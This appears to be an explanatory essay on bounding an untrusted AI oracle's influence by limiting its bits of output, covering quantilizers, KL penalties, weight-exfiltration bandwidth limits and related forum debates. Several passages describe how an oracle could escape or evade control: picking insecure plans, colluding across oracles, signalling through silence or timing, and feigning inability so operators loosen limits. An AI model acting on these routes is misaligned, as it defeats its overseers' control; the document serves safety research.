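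*Towards Measures of Optimisation* also considers measures that account for how much better one outcome is than another, but finds a problem with each. For example, one measures every outcome relative to the worst possible one, so adding a bad enough outcome to the list can push the score as low as we like, even if that outcome has no chance of happening.

### Touchette and Lloyd's limit

The counterexample appears to contradict a theorem in control theory. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2000) studies devices designed to make a system more predictable, such as a thermostat that keeps a room at a steady temperature. It proves that each bit of information such a device gathers about the system lets it reduce the system's entropy by at most one bit more than it could without any information.

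Let X be the state of the system beforehand, X′ its state afterwards, and C the action that the device chooses. Then

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

The left side is the reduction in entropy. ΔH_open is the largest reduction a device can achieve "open-loop", meaning without observing the system, and I(X;C) is the information the device has gathered.

In the simplest example, a system is in state 0 or state 1, and a device can either leave it alone or flip it. If both states are equally likely, a device that can't see the system can't reduce the uncertainty, because the state is just as uncertain after a flip. If the device can see the state, it can flip every 1 and leave every 0, so the system always ends in state 0. The device has then gathered one bit of information and removed one bit of entropy, which is the maximum possible.

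*Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* gives a simple proof that a device can't reduce the uncertainty about a system's state by more than I(X;C) + ΔH_open on average. Observing the system reduces the uncertainty from H(X) to H(X) − I(X;C) on average. The device then takes an action, which can remove at most ΔH_open more. Somebody who doesn't know what the device saw is at least as uncertain about the final state as somebody who does, so the limit holds for them too.

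The theorem is compatible with the counterexample, in which a 50-bit password gives a sender a million bits of steering. This is partly because the theorem is about entropy, which measures how unpredictable the outcome is. A sender without the password will almost certainly get a string of zeros, while a sender with it can produce any message they choose. The outcome is highly predictable in both cases, so its entropy is close to zero. The password gives the sender a choice of outcomes, and entropy doesn't measure that choice.

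We can also change the counterexample so that entropy does fall. Suppose the far end of the channel starts with a million random bits, and a wrong password leaves them unchanged. A sender who knows the password can replace them with a fixed message, which removes a million bits of entropy. A sender who guesses removes about a billionth of a bit on average. So 50 bits of information appear to have reduced entropy by a million bits.

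The theorem still holds because ΔH_open is defined as the largest reduction that an open-loop device could achieve from *any* starting probabilities, not just the actual ones. Touchette and Lloyd make this explicit in the longer paper. If the starting probabilities made the password certain to be 50 zeros, a device that always enters 50 zeros would remove a million bits without observing anything. ΔH_open is therefore a million bits, and the theorem allows a reduction of up to 1,000,050 bits.

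Readers can check this by hand with a small game. A computer picks a random string of five binary digits, and a player enters a string of the same length. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise, it outputs its own string. The player wants the output to be as predictable as possible. Before entering a string, the player may see some of the computer's digits, and then enters ones for the rest.

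| Digits seen | Chance of a match | Entropy of the output | Reduction from the latest digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 32 | 4.94 bits | – |
| 1 | 1 in 16 | 4.85 bits | 0.09 bits |
| 2 | 1 in 8 | 4.64 bits | 0.21 bits |
| 3 | 1 in 4 | 4.11 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 4 | 1 in 2 | 2.83 bits | 1.28 bits |
| 5 | Certain | 0 bits | 2.83 bits |

Each digit is one bit of information, but the last one reduces the entropy by 2.83 bits. The theorem permits this because it limits only the total reduction. An open-loop player can remove at most one bit from any starting point, so a player who sees all five digits can remove at most six bits and actually removes five.

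The theorem applies to a single action. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) notes that Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to a more general class of cost functions, but someone still has to specify the costs. Touchette and Lloyd themselves note that controlling a system takes more than limiting its entropy.

### Restricting what the AI receives

Touchette and Lloyd's limit has inspired a proposal to restrict an AI's inputs instead of its outputs. The proposal assumes that the AI draws every conclusion its information supports, so greater intelligence would not help it. Such an AI knows only what its designers built in and what it has observed since. If escaping requires a minimum amount of information about the outside world, and the operators keep the AI below that minimum, it can't escape.

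Its proponents accept that this would be difficult in practice, since even a crude camera might reveal vibrations from nearby voices or changes in magnetic fields. They suggest that operators might withhold only information useful for escaping, or delay all information by a day so that the AI can't react quickly to events. These versions would be more practical, but the first would give up the guarantee that comes from limiting all information.

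They also reply to the password counterexample, arguing that a password is useful only if the AI can follow up by gathering more information, which the operators would prevent. This doesn't quite answer the counterexample, because the sender submits the password and the message together and doesn't need to gather anything afterward. Their stronger point is that the AI's prior knowledge matters too, since a sender has to know something about the world to choose a message worth sending. But if the world is regular, that knowledge can be very compact, as the 90-bit description of the loop shows.

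Restricting inputs makes some kinds of harm harder, because giving the oracle less information can lower S but can't raise it. For instance, an oracle that can't tell patients apart can't pick out the ones a drug would kill.

Other kinds of harm need almost no information. Touchette and Lloyd showed that if uncertainty about a chaotic system at least doubles at every step whatever a controller does, the controller must gather at least one bit per step to stop the uncertainty from growing. Limiting an AI's input could therefore prevent it from keeping such a system stable, but would not prevent it from letting the system go out of control. For example, a pilot needs a constant flow of information to hold a helicopter steady, but almost none to crash it.

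The number of bits received doesn't limit the size of the effect either. If the lock with the hidden coin toss were on a safe containing $1 million, an oracle that learned how the coin landed would receive only one bit but could decide what happened to all of the money.

Operators also have to give an oracle enough information to answer the question. An oracle that advises the government on which of two dams to repair needs information about which one is about to burst. That information is a single bit, and it is enough for the oracle to name the wrong dam on purpose.

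## What a bit limit does guarantee

If the government picks one of the two dams at random, its expected loss is $50 million. A dishonest oracle doubles that loss, and no oracle with only two possible answers could more than double it. A similar guarantee holds for every bit limit.

### The 2^k bound

Suppose an AI must choose one of N outputs, where N is at most 2^k, and nothing else about the AI affects what happens afterwards. Let E be any event, such as a flood. Now suppose that a machine secretly replaces the AI and picks each output with equal probability. The readers can't tell the difference, so they respond to each output exactly as they would if the AI had sent it. The probability of E is then the average over the list,

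P_random(E) = (1/N) Σ_y P(E | do(Y = y)).

An AI that wants E to happen can do no better than send the output that makes E most likely. One term of a sum of probabilities can't exceed the whole sum, so

P_AI(E) ≤ max_y P(E | do(Y = y)) ≤ N × P_random(E) ≤ 2^k × P_random(E).

The middle step assumes the AI knows nothing about the circumstances, but the final bound holds even if it knows everything about them. In any circumstances, the AI can bring about E only if at least one output on the list would lead to it. The probability that at least one of N things is true is at most the sum of their probabilities, and here that sum is again N × P_random(E).

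With the drug that saves 10% of patients and kills another 10%, for example, an oracle that could predict each patient's response could double the death rate from 10% to 20%.

A commenter on *A Boxed AI*, the forum post that looked for a safe number of bits between 1 and 140,000, made the same point informally. The commenter imagined that the AI's two possible answers lead, through chaos, to different futures, and that in one of them burglars break in and let the AI out. The commenter reckoned that, at worst, the choice of answer nearly doubles the chance of release. That could be bad if the chance was not tiny to begin with, for instance because a powerful faction was already planning to seize the AI.

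The table gives the highest probability that the bound allows.

| Probability with random outputs | 1 bit | 10 bits | 20 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | about 1 in 1,000 | no limit |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | no limit | no limit |
| 30% | 60% | no limit | no limit |

With 20 bits there are 1,048,576 possible outputs, so the bound for a one-in-a-million event is above 100% and rules nothing out.

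Operators who rely on the bound have to count every output the AI can produce. If a yes/no oracle can also stay silent, it has three outputs and could triple the probability of an event. The timing of a reply can also carry information. Another commenter on *A Boxed AI* calculated that if the AI could choose when to reply within a millisecond, down to the shortest interval physicists consider meaningful, a three-bit reply could in principle carry about 137 bits. The post's author answered that a simple program could hold every reply until a ten-second mark and send a random one if the AI had sent nothing. The AI would then control neither when a reply is sent nor whether one is sent.

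The comparison with random outputs also requires that readers believe the random output came from the oracle. If a general has promised to launch missiles when the oracle answers "yes", a random answer launches them half the time. The bound then allows a launch probability of 100%, so it doesn't limit the risk.

More generally, N × P_random(E) is the sum of the probabilities of E over every output on the list. If one output out of 1,024 is certain to cause a disaster and the others are harmless, random outputs cause it about 0.1% of the time. The bound is then 100%, which is correct because the AI could choose that output every time. Operators can use the bound only if they already have reason to think the sum is small, which requires knowing something about the response function.

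### Losses and gains

The same argument applies to the size of a loss. If the loss L is never negative, then

E[L | AI] ≤ 2^k × E[L | random].

For example, if a city chooses at random among eight evacuation routes and expects ten deaths, an AI that picks the route can raise the expected number to at most 80. This holds even if one route has a small chance of killing thousands.

The bound fails when an answer can lead to a gain as well as a loss. Suppose one of two answers earns the operators M dollars and the other costs them M dollars. A random answer earns them nothing on average, so the bound, which is twice the average loss from a random answer, is zero. But the AI can choose the losing answer every time, and M can be as large as we like.

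The bound holds if we instead measure how far each outcome falls short of the best one. The shortfalls are then 0 and 2M, a random answer falls short by M on average, and the AI can at most double that to 2M. But 2M is the difference between the two outcomes, which we already knew.

The bound therefore helps most with harms, such as accidental deaths, that rarely follow random outputs and are not offset by benefits in the calculation. It helps less with investment profits, because a random investment may break even on average although some choices would ruin the investor.

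### The capacity theorem

Researchers on information leakage have a matching theorem about the people who read an output. As explained earlier, a gain function g gives the value of each guess about a secret X, and V_g is the expected gain from the best guess. For any channel from X to an output Y, any prior probabilities and any gain function without negative gains,

V_g(X|Y) ≤ V_g(X) × Σ_y max_x p(y|x).

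The logarithm of the sum on the right is the channel's **min-capacity**. Each term in the sum is at most 1, so the sum is at most the number of possible outputs. A k-bit answer can therefore multiply the reader's expected gain by at most 2^k.

The proof is short. By definition,

V_g(X|Y) = Σ_y max_w Σ_x p(x) p(y|x) g(w, x).

For each output y, we replace p(y|x) with its largest value over all x. If no gain is negative, this cannot decrease the total. The largest value doesn't depend on x, so we can move it outside the inner sum, which leaves V_g(X).

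*Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) traces this result to the paper by Alvim and colleagues that introduced gain functions, and calls it by its nickname, the "miracle" theorem. It seems miraculous that a designer can limit what every possible adversary gains without knowing what any of them wants. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016) adds that some adversary always reaches the limit, so nobody can lower it without further assumptions.

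The student who overheard the answer to the 99-mark question came close to this limit, nearly doubling their expected mark. But suppose a different exam has a single true/false question, where a correct answer earns one mark and a wrong answer loses one. Overhearing the answer raises a guessing student's expected mark from zero to one. No multiple of zero is one, so the theorem fails here for the same reason as the bound on losses.

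The theorem also limits how much good a short answer can do. When gains can't be negative, one bit can at most double what the operators would have gained by acting on their own best guess, even if the oracle is honest.

### Choosing from a trusted source

Random outputs are a poor standard for long answers. A random string of a million characters is almost certainly gibberish, which is harmless but useless. Multiplying its tiny risk by the number of possible strings gives a bound too large to rule anything out. A better standard would be a source of actions that people already trust.

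Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used such a standard in her work on **quantilizers**. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts with a probability distribution over actions, such as how likely a human is to take each one. It ranks the actions by how well they seem to serve a goal and picks one at random from the top fraction q (the top tenth if q = 0.1).

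Because it spreads its choice over the whole of that fraction, a quantilizer can make no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was before. If D(a) is the probability that the trusted source would produce action a, then

P(quantilizer picks a) ≤ D(a) / q.

Suppose every action does some hidden amount of harm that is never negative. The expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that from the trusted source, and from a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. Setting q to 2^−k gives the same factor as a limit of k bits.

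The operators of an untrusted oracle can get this guarantee without relying on it to randomize honestly. They draw 2^k proposals from the trusted source, and the oracle chooses one. It can choose a particular harmful action a only if a is among the proposals, which happens with probability at most 2^k × D(a).

For example, suppose a team of doctors draws up treatment plans, one in 10,000 of which would do serious harm, and nobody can tell which. If an oracle chooses among eight of these plans, the chance of serious harm is at most eight in 10,000. The plans may be hundreds of pages long, but the oracle has only three bits of choice. If it wrote the plan itself, a limit of hundreds of pages would guarantee almost nothing.

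A commenter on *Explained Simply*, a forum introduction to quantilizers, said that sampling several actions and taking the best is simpler than building a true quantilizer and almost as good. Another reader had worried that a superintelligence could flood the list of possible actions with thousands of slight variations on one dangerous action. Someone replied that the superintelligence doesn't write the list, because the samples come from a model of what trusted people would do.

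How much the number of bits matters also depends on how the choice is structured. *A Boxed AI* suggests collecting 200 possible research projects from scientists and letting the AI name the ten that deserve more money. There are about 22 quadrillion ways to choose ten from 200, so the answer takes 55 bits, and the 2^k bound is too weak to be useful. But a random choice would include each project one time in 20, so the AI can make any one project at most 20 times as likely to get the money. If each project does its harm separately, the expected harm is also at most 20 times as high as with a random choice.

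*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) considers the case where the hidden part of an action's value can be positive as well as negative. Taylor's guarantee still holds if the hidden benefits have a known upper limit. If hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, the only strategy with any guarantee is to imitate the trusted source exactly.

For example, suppose human traders choose equally often between two trades, one with a hidden profit of M and the other with a hidden loss of M. On average, they break even. A system that chooses the losing trade 51% of the time behaves almost the same way, but it loses an average of 0.02M per trade, which can be any amount because M has no limit.

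Quantilizers may still help in practice where they have no guarantee. Carey tested them in three simulated games, each with a stated reward that differed from the true goal. In one, the system controlled a hopping figure and was rewarded according to how far the figure leaned forward, so a system that maximized the reward made it lean forward and fall over. Quantilizers did better than maximizers at the true goal in all three games. Compared with plain imitation of the human players, the 0.01-quantilizer did much better in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two. The guarantee applied only in one of those two, a pinball game, so we can't learn much from these results about when the guarantee matters.

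Finding the trusted source is the harder problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. It asks where trusted distributions come from, how anyone would estimate their expected error, and how to choose an acceptable level of risk. It also warns that making q smaller will appear to improve performance while the risk rises, possibly until a sudden failure. Similarly, letting an oracle choose from more proposals will make its answers look better while the risk rises, and the operators won't see the hidden harm until it happens.

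### Noisy channels

Operators can also limit information by adding noise. Suppose an oracle may say "yes" or "no", but a machine randomly flips one answer in ten before anybody reads it. Without the noise, the oracle can at most double the probability that an outcome would have if the answers were random. The flips reduce this maximum factor from 2 to 1.8. If the machine flips half of the answers, the factor is 1 and the oracle has no influence.

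Capacity gives another bound, which limits the difference between outcomes instead of their ratio. Suppose the value v of the outcome always lies within a range of size R, and the channel has a capacity of C bits. Then for any two messages x and x′ that the oracle might send,

|E[v | do(x)] − E[v | do(x′)]| ≤ R × √(2 ln 2 × C).

The derivation uses two standard facts. First, any channel of capacity C has a reference distribution of received outputs that is within C bits of the distribution each message produces, measured by relative entropy. Second, by Pinsker's inequality, if two distributions are D bits apart, the probability of any event differs between them by at most √(D ln 2 / 2). Each message can therefore shift a probability by at most √(C ln 2 / 2) from its value under the reference distribution, so the probabilities under two messages can differ by at most twice that, or √(2 ln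 2 × C). The average of a quantity with range R can differ by at most R times as much.

Even a capacity of 0.01 bits allows a difference of up to about 11.8% of the range. A machine that delivers the oracle's answer 55.9% of the time and flips it otherwise has about this capacity and can reach that maximum. If the oracle knows which dam is about to burst, the government's expected loss is $44.1 million when the oracle answers honestly and $55.9 million when it answers dishonestly. The difference is $11.8 million out of a possible $100 million.

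Because of the square root, reducing the capacity by a factor of 100 reduces the largest difference only by a factor of 10. At 0.0001 bits, that difference is still about 1.2% of the range. Above about 0.72 bits, the bound exceeds the whole range, so it doesn't limit the difference.

Noise also reduces the benefit of honest answers. This machine cuts what an honest oracle saves the government from $50 million to $5.9 million.

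### Average divergence and heavy tails

The bound for noisy channels applies only when the range of possible losses is known. If losses are unbounded, limiting the average amount of information may not limit the expected loss at all.

Developers often rely on an average of this kind when they train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a model to earn high scores from a reward function that they have learned from people's judgements. The reward function is never quite right, so they also penalize the model for departing too far from the one they started with. They measure the departure by relative entropy, which in this field usually goes by the name of KL divergence:

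D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x) / Q(x)).

Here Q gives the original model's probabilities and P gives the new ones. The formula averages the logarithm of the ratio between them, so a rare event can become many times more likely without adding much to the total if it stays rare.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that this can defeat the penalty when the reward has a **heavy tail**, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. For any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, there is another with as high a mean as we like and as small a divergence from the original as we like. To construct it, we move a little probability to values above a very high threshold. The higher the threshold, the less probability we need to move to keep the mean high. If the tail is light, a small divergence keeps the mean close to the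 original.

Kwa and colleagues were concerned with rewards, but their mathematics applies equally to losses. Suppose a loss exceeds t with probability t^−2 for every t above 1. Its mean is 2, and it exceeds a million only once in a trillion times. Now raise that chance to 0.1%. The average loss above a million is two million, so the mean rises to about

0.999 × 2 + 0.001 × 2,000,000 ≈ 2,002.

The divergence is

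0.001 × log₂(0.001 / 10^−12) + 0.999 × log₂ 0.999 ≈ 0.028 bits.

We can make the mean higher with even less divergence. If we give losses above a trillion a probability of one in a million, the mean rises to about two million and the divergence is about 0.00006 bits.

A limit on the number of outputs does not have this weakness. In the example with a mean of 2,002, losses above a million became a billion times as likely. An AI with two possible outputs could at most double the probability of those losses compared with random outputs, so it could raise a mean of 2 to no more than 4. The 2^k bound works for heavy tails because it limits the largest ratio between the two probabilities of any outcome, as a quantilizer does. An average over many outputs can be small even when one of the ratios is huge.

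This problem may not affect current training much. Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models and found that their rewards were mostly consistent with light tails. They then used an optimization method to search for text with extreme rewards. A model that produced the best text they found 1% of the time would have diverged from the original by about 19 bits and raised its average reward by less than 0.03. But they could search only a tiny part of the possible texts, and they point out that some rewards we might want to use, such as financial returns, are known to have heavy tails. Their theorem also shows only that bad policies with a small divergence exist, and they thought training would more often produce other policies.

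### How common are dangerous outputs?

Every useful version of the bound starts from the probability that something goes wrong when nobody is choosing maliciously. In 2024, this base rate became the main point of disagreement over *How to safely use an optimizer*, a forum post by Fischer.

Fischer imagined an oracle that is very good at finding solutions but might choose one that also serves a goal of its own. The operators can check whether a solution meets their requirements, but they can't tell whether it is dangerous. Fischer assumed that dangerous solutions are rare even among those that pass the check, because a plan has to be highly optimized to serve a hostile goal.

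The operators then choose a random hash function, which assigns a random-looking number to every possible solution, and accept only solutions with one arbitrarily chosen number. This leaves a small random sample of the otherwise acceptable solutions.

Suppose a trillion plans pass the operators' check and 1,000 of them are dangerous. If one plan in a billion meets the random requirement, about 1,000 acceptable plans remain, and the chance that any of them is dangerous is at most one in a million. Each plan may be millions of bits long, but the oracle has only about ten bits of choice. The 2^k bound gives the same answer, since one plan in a billion is dangerous and the oracle chooses from about 1,000.

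If the requirement is strict enough to leave only one acceptable plan, the oracle can only output that plan or nothing. As Fischer noted, this setup is roughly a quantilizer, because the operators receive a random plan from those that pass the check.

The method can fail if the oracle pretends that it can't find a solution. The operators might respond by relaxing the requirement until one plan in 1,000 satisfies it, and then about one dangerous plan would remain on average. Fischer suggested comparing several oracles to catch such a pretense. He admitted that he didn't know how strict to make the requirement in practice, but thought a wide range of settings would work, because taking over the world is so difficult that plans for doing it must be extremely rare.

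One critic disagreed with Fischer, arguing that an AI doesn't need an ingenious plan to escape, because ordinary plans are insecure unless somebody works hard to secure them. In the critic's example, an oracle produces a plan for curing cancer that involves storing data on rented computers. The plan is honest, so there is no sabotage for the operators to find, but nobody remembers to change the default password on the databases. Within hours, strangers have copied everything, including the oracle, and are running it without its safeguards.

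The critic then gave the oracle one bit of malicious choice, between two respectable database programs, MongoDB and PostgreSQL. In this example, only the MongoDB plan might lead to a leak, because people often leave that program insecure. Choosing MongoDB every time raises the oracle's chance of release from somewhere in the middle to nearly 100%.

Fischer replied that ordinary security failures are easier to prevent, since the operators are defending against people and accidents instead of a superintelligence. The operators could keep the oracle off the internet and carry out its plan on a different machine. The critic answered that people have connected language models to the internet anyway. Fischer agreed, and said that his proposal doesn't solve the problem of getting everybody to be careful.

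Another commenter objected to how the critic had counted the bit. If two plans survive the random requirement, the oracle can choose between them, but it can't choose which detail of a plan to change. Fischer agreed, and said that measuring optimization in bits is "a lot more subtle than it appears at first sight".

The correction makes a difference. Let p be the proportion of acceptable plans that would lead to a leak. If two random plans survive, the chance that at least one of them is leaky is

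1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p².

If half of all acceptable plans are leaky, a malicious oracle can choose a leaky one 75% of the time, which is less than the critic claimed. But the operators would be in serious trouble even without a malicious oracle, because a plan chosen at random would be leaky half the time. If only one plan in a million is leaky, the oracle's choice raises the risk to about two in a million, and Fischer's method works well.

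The disagreement is therefore mostly about p, which probably depends on the task. If the operators want a mathematical proof that a computer can check, it is hard to see how more than a tiny fraction of valid proofs could be dangerous. If they want a plan that involves hundreds of decisions about software, the critic's assumption seems more realistic. Fischer accepted that releasing the oracle would be a useful step toward many ambitious goals, and said it was overwhelmingly important to avoid using the method for goals where many acceptable solutions would include releasing it.

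### Harms that need many bits

A bit limit directly protects against harms that have an extremely low base rate because they require a lot of information the recipient doesn't already have.

One example is copying an AI's weights, the numbers that it learned in training and that somebody would need in order to run it elsewhere. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of eight bits each, and that outsiders can't predict any of them. The chance of guessing the whole file is 2^−n, where n is eight trillion. If the outsiders receive k bits of help, the 2^k bound raises this to at most

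2^k × 2^−n = 2^−(n−k).

Someone who received a trillion bits of information about an eight-trillion-bit file would still have to guess the other seven trillion. Nobody can run an exact copy of the file without having all of it, so the operators don't need to predict how anyone will respond to the output.

In practice, operators would limit the rate at which data leaves the computers that hold the weights. In 2025, Anthropic described using limits on outbound bandwidth for this purpose. At ten gigabits per second, the file in this example would take about 13 minutes to send. At one megabit per second, it would take about 93 days, which gives the operators much more time to notice the transfer.

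Real weights are partly predictable, so a thief could compress the file, and might also accept a less accurate copy. A version with two bits per weight would take 23 days to extract instead of 93, but the thief would still need trillions of bits.

The same reasoning can apply to a long, unfamiliar technical design, as long as the recipient lacks the details. But if 1,024 complete designs are public and only one works, the oracle can identify it with ten bits.

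A short message can also open a faster route, as the 50-bit password did. If another copy of the weights sits on a server with an unrestricted connection, an outsider may need only the server's 256-bit access key. A limit of one megabit per second would delay the weights for three months but let the key through in about a quarter of a millisecond.

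## Repeated, combined and copied outputs

Operators usually limit the bits in each answer, but a system in use gives many answers to many people. An oracle that can say only "yes" or "no" can reveal a 256-bit access key in 256 answers.

### Safe answers in unsafe combinations

If each output carries k bits, a series of n outputs can take up to 2^(nk) different forms. Two five-bit answers have 1,024 possible combinations, and six have about a billion. Operators who have checked each of the 32 possible five-bit answers individually have therefore checked very few of the sequences the oracle can send over several answers.

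Two safe answers can be dangerous together. Suppose a hospital asks one oracle to choose a painkiller from a list and another to choose a blood thinner from a second list. Aspirin is a sensible entry on the first list and warfarin on the second, but a patient who takes both has a higher risk of serious bleeding. Armstrong and O'Rourke note more generally that a list L may contain only safe answers even though L × L, the set of pairs of answers from L, contains dangerous pairs.

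In one example, the operators are confident that any message of up to five bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes ten bits. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and a second oracle for the rest. If the operators can't judge the first half until they have the second, the oracles can collude by each supplying half of a dangerous message. The operators then read the whole message and release both oracles. The oracles might not need to communicate if each could work out what the other would send.

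The remedy is to check each part before asking for the next. The operators run the first oracle, verify that its output is half of the correct answer, reward it and shut it down before they start the second.

Only some questions allow each part of an answer to be checked separately. Suppose one of 1,024 light bulbs is dead, and the bulbs hang in 32 strings of 32. The first oracle can name the string, and an electrician can test it before the second oracle names the bulb. The test leaves the first oracle little freedom, since only the right answer passes. But if the question is which of 1,024 combinations opens a safe, nobody can check the first half of the combination separately, because half a combination won't open the safe. Under the rules of *Contest*, entrants generally could not use several oracles on the same problem, and anyone who wanted to had to justify it.

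The 2^k bound also weakens as answers accumulate, because the factor for n answers of k bits each is 2^(nk). Twenty yes/no answers can multiply the probability of an event by as much as one 20-bit answer can.

But this is the worst case, where a single event depends on the whole series. If answer i affects only its own loss Lᵢ, and losses are never negative, then

E[L₁ + … + Lₙ | AI] ≤ 2^k × E[L₁ + … + Lₙ | random].

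If a government asks an untrusted oracle to choose one dam from each of 20 unrelated pairs, following its advice can at most double the expected total loss compared with choosing at random. This guarantee fails if the dams are all on one river, where a flood from one dam can burst the next. The oracle sends 20 bits in both cases, so the operators have to check whether one dam's failure could cause another's.

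### Silence and timing

The choices that operators forget to count, such as silence and the timing of a reply, add up over a series of questions. If there are a permitted answers and t moments when one could arrive, and the oracle may also stay silent, it has

a × t + 1

possible outputs. A yes/no oracle that can reply in any minute of an hour therefore has 121 outputs, or about 6.9 bits. Over ten questions it can send 69 bits, although its operators might believe that they have allowed ten.

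Even if every reply arrives at a fixed time, an AI that can also stay silent can produce 59,049 different series of ten answers, instead of the 1,024 the operators expected. Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid this undercount by including the blank answer in the list of allowed answers, which leaves room for 31 others when the output is five bits.

An oracle's silence can convey information, which is easiest to overlook when the operators have tried to leave it no choice of words. In the strictest version of Fischer's method, the oracle can only hand over the one acceptable plan or withhold it. A commenter on *How to safely use an optimizer* pointed out that this still gives the oracle a channel of one bit per query. The commenter asked whether it could conquer the world in "one awkwardly delivered kilobyte or less", which would take about 8,000 queries, and answered "Maybe". Fischer agreed, and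 thought the danger could be considerably worse if the oracle tricked people into asking more questions, asking different ones, or relaxing the requirement too far.

### When answers change the questions

Operators who write down 20 yes/no questions in advance can inspect all 20. If they choose each question in the light of the previous answers, there is one possible first question, two possible second questions and four possible third questions. In total there could be

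1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^19 = 1,048,575

different questions. The oracle still has 2^20 ways to answer, but its early answers now also determine what people ask it later.

A government might ask whether either of its dams needs repair, and ask which one only if the answer is "yes". A false "no" would then prevent the second question. Correct answers can also contribute to later harm. If an oracle is right about 1,000 transformers, the grid manager may stop sending inspectors to check its advice. The next wrong answer will then do more damage than a wrong answer at the start would have done, even though it still contains only one bit.

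An oracle could have a reason to do this without wanting to escape. In the discussion under *Contest*, a commenter noted that an oracle that cares about its performance beyond the current question has an incentive to answer the first question so that the second is easier. Episodic rewards are meant to remove this incentive.

The answers can also change the limit. One forum contributor proposed that an oracle prove to a simple, trusted program that it chooses its answer at random, with no answer more than c times as likely as under some default distribution over acceptable answers. If c is 1, the oracle has to use the default probabilities and can decide only whether to let the operators have an answer. Each doubling of c makes the oracle's task easier but gives it one more bit of influence.

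The contributor warned that starting with c = 1 and doubling it until the oracle answers would be disastrous if the oracle can cooperate with itself across attempts, because it would use each bit of influence to obtain another. Ten refusals would raise c to 1,024, loosening the limit by ten bits, even though the oracle stayed within the limit on every attempt.

We can calculate the risk of the whole procedure. Let p be the probability that an answer drawn from the default distribution is dangerous. An attempt with limit c then produces a dangerous answer with probability at most c × p. If the operators are willing to go as far as C, the total risk is at most

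p × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + C) = (2C − 1) × p.

With p at one in a million and C at 1,024, this risk is about 0.2%, though the operators may think it is one in a million because they began at c = 1. The risk depends almost entirely on the loosest limit they would accept, so they should choose that limit before they start. If they would keep raising c until they got an answer, they have no limit.

Fischer's method has the same weakness. One commenter advised giving up on any oracle that deceptively withholds answers, but it is hard to know when an oracle is doing this. Fischer proposed comparing several oracles, but a footnote in *How to safely use an optimizer* concedes that this would fail if every oracle above a certain level of ability adopted the same strategy. Each might reason that oracles like itself should refuse a certain class of problem so that people would relax the constraint. In reply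 to a similar worry, Fischer said that the oracles would have to predict, for all kinds of questions, whether people had found the answers or could estimate how many there were. That would be hard even for a very capable system. Coordination would be easier if the oracles were copies of one model, since they would tend to make the same choice anyway.

### One answer for a million people

Copying an answer adds no information to it, but the effects of the copies add up. If a million people receive the same "yes" or "no", their answers together have at most one bit of entropy, because anyone who has seen one answer knows the rest.

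Suppose a million customers of a solvent bank each ask an AI assistant whether their money is safe there. Each assistant has a 1% chance of wrongly saying "no", and anyone who hears "no" withdraws their savings. The bank has enough cash for 50,000 withdrawals. The table compares assistants that err independently with assistants that all give the same answer.

| | Independent answers | One copied answer |
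|---|---|---|
| Entropy of all the answers | about 81,000 bits | about 0.08 bits |
| Average number of withdrawals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance that the bank runs out of cash | practically zero | 1% |

With independent answers, the number of withdrawals is almost always within a few hundred of 10,000, which the bank can handle. With a copied answer, usually nobody withdraws anything, but one time in a hundred everybody does. Copying has cut the information by a factor of a million and made a bank failure possible. The withdrawals also reinforce one another, since each one leaves less cash for everybody else. If the bank collapses because customers acted on the "no", their money really isn't safe there, and the answer has become true.

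As with the siren, the low probability offers little comfort if an untrusted AI is in control.

Something similar happened to the stock market on 23 April 2013, when hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a news agency, and posted a false report that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The account had nearly two million followers, according to DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic*. MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013) reports that the Dow Jones index fell from 14,697 to 14,554, or about 1%. KQED cites a Reuters estimate that the companies in the S&P 500 index lost $136.5 billion in value. Prices recovered almost as quickly as they had fallen, after the agency and the White House denied the report.

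The message was about 70 characters long, which is less than 600 bits of ordinary computer text. It would have contained the same number of bits if the hackers had sent it to one shopkeeper. The denial that reversed the fall was also short, and it worked because it reached the same people. Some of the readers may have been trading programs. Daily Maverick reported that some traders attributed both the fall and the rebound to automatic trading, although this was their impression and not the result of an investigation.

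The $136.5 billion overstates the lasting damage, because the market regained most of it within minutes. People who sold at the bottom lost money to those who bought from them. A false message that led to something irreversible would have been worse, even with a smaller audience.

### Different models, similar mistakes

AI products now reach far more people than that Twitter account did. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reports OpenAI's figure of 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in September and October 2026. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* reports about a billion monthly users for Google's Gemini app and over a billion for Meta AI, and notes that monthly figures aren't directly comparable with weekly ones.

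Chatbot users ask different questions, and a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, so a billion users do not all get the same answer. But if one in 1,000 ChatGPT users asked about the same bank in the same week, and ChatGPT made the same mistake in every answer, 1.2 million people would see it.

Using models from several companies would help if the models made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on over 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. If they had picked among the wrong options at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

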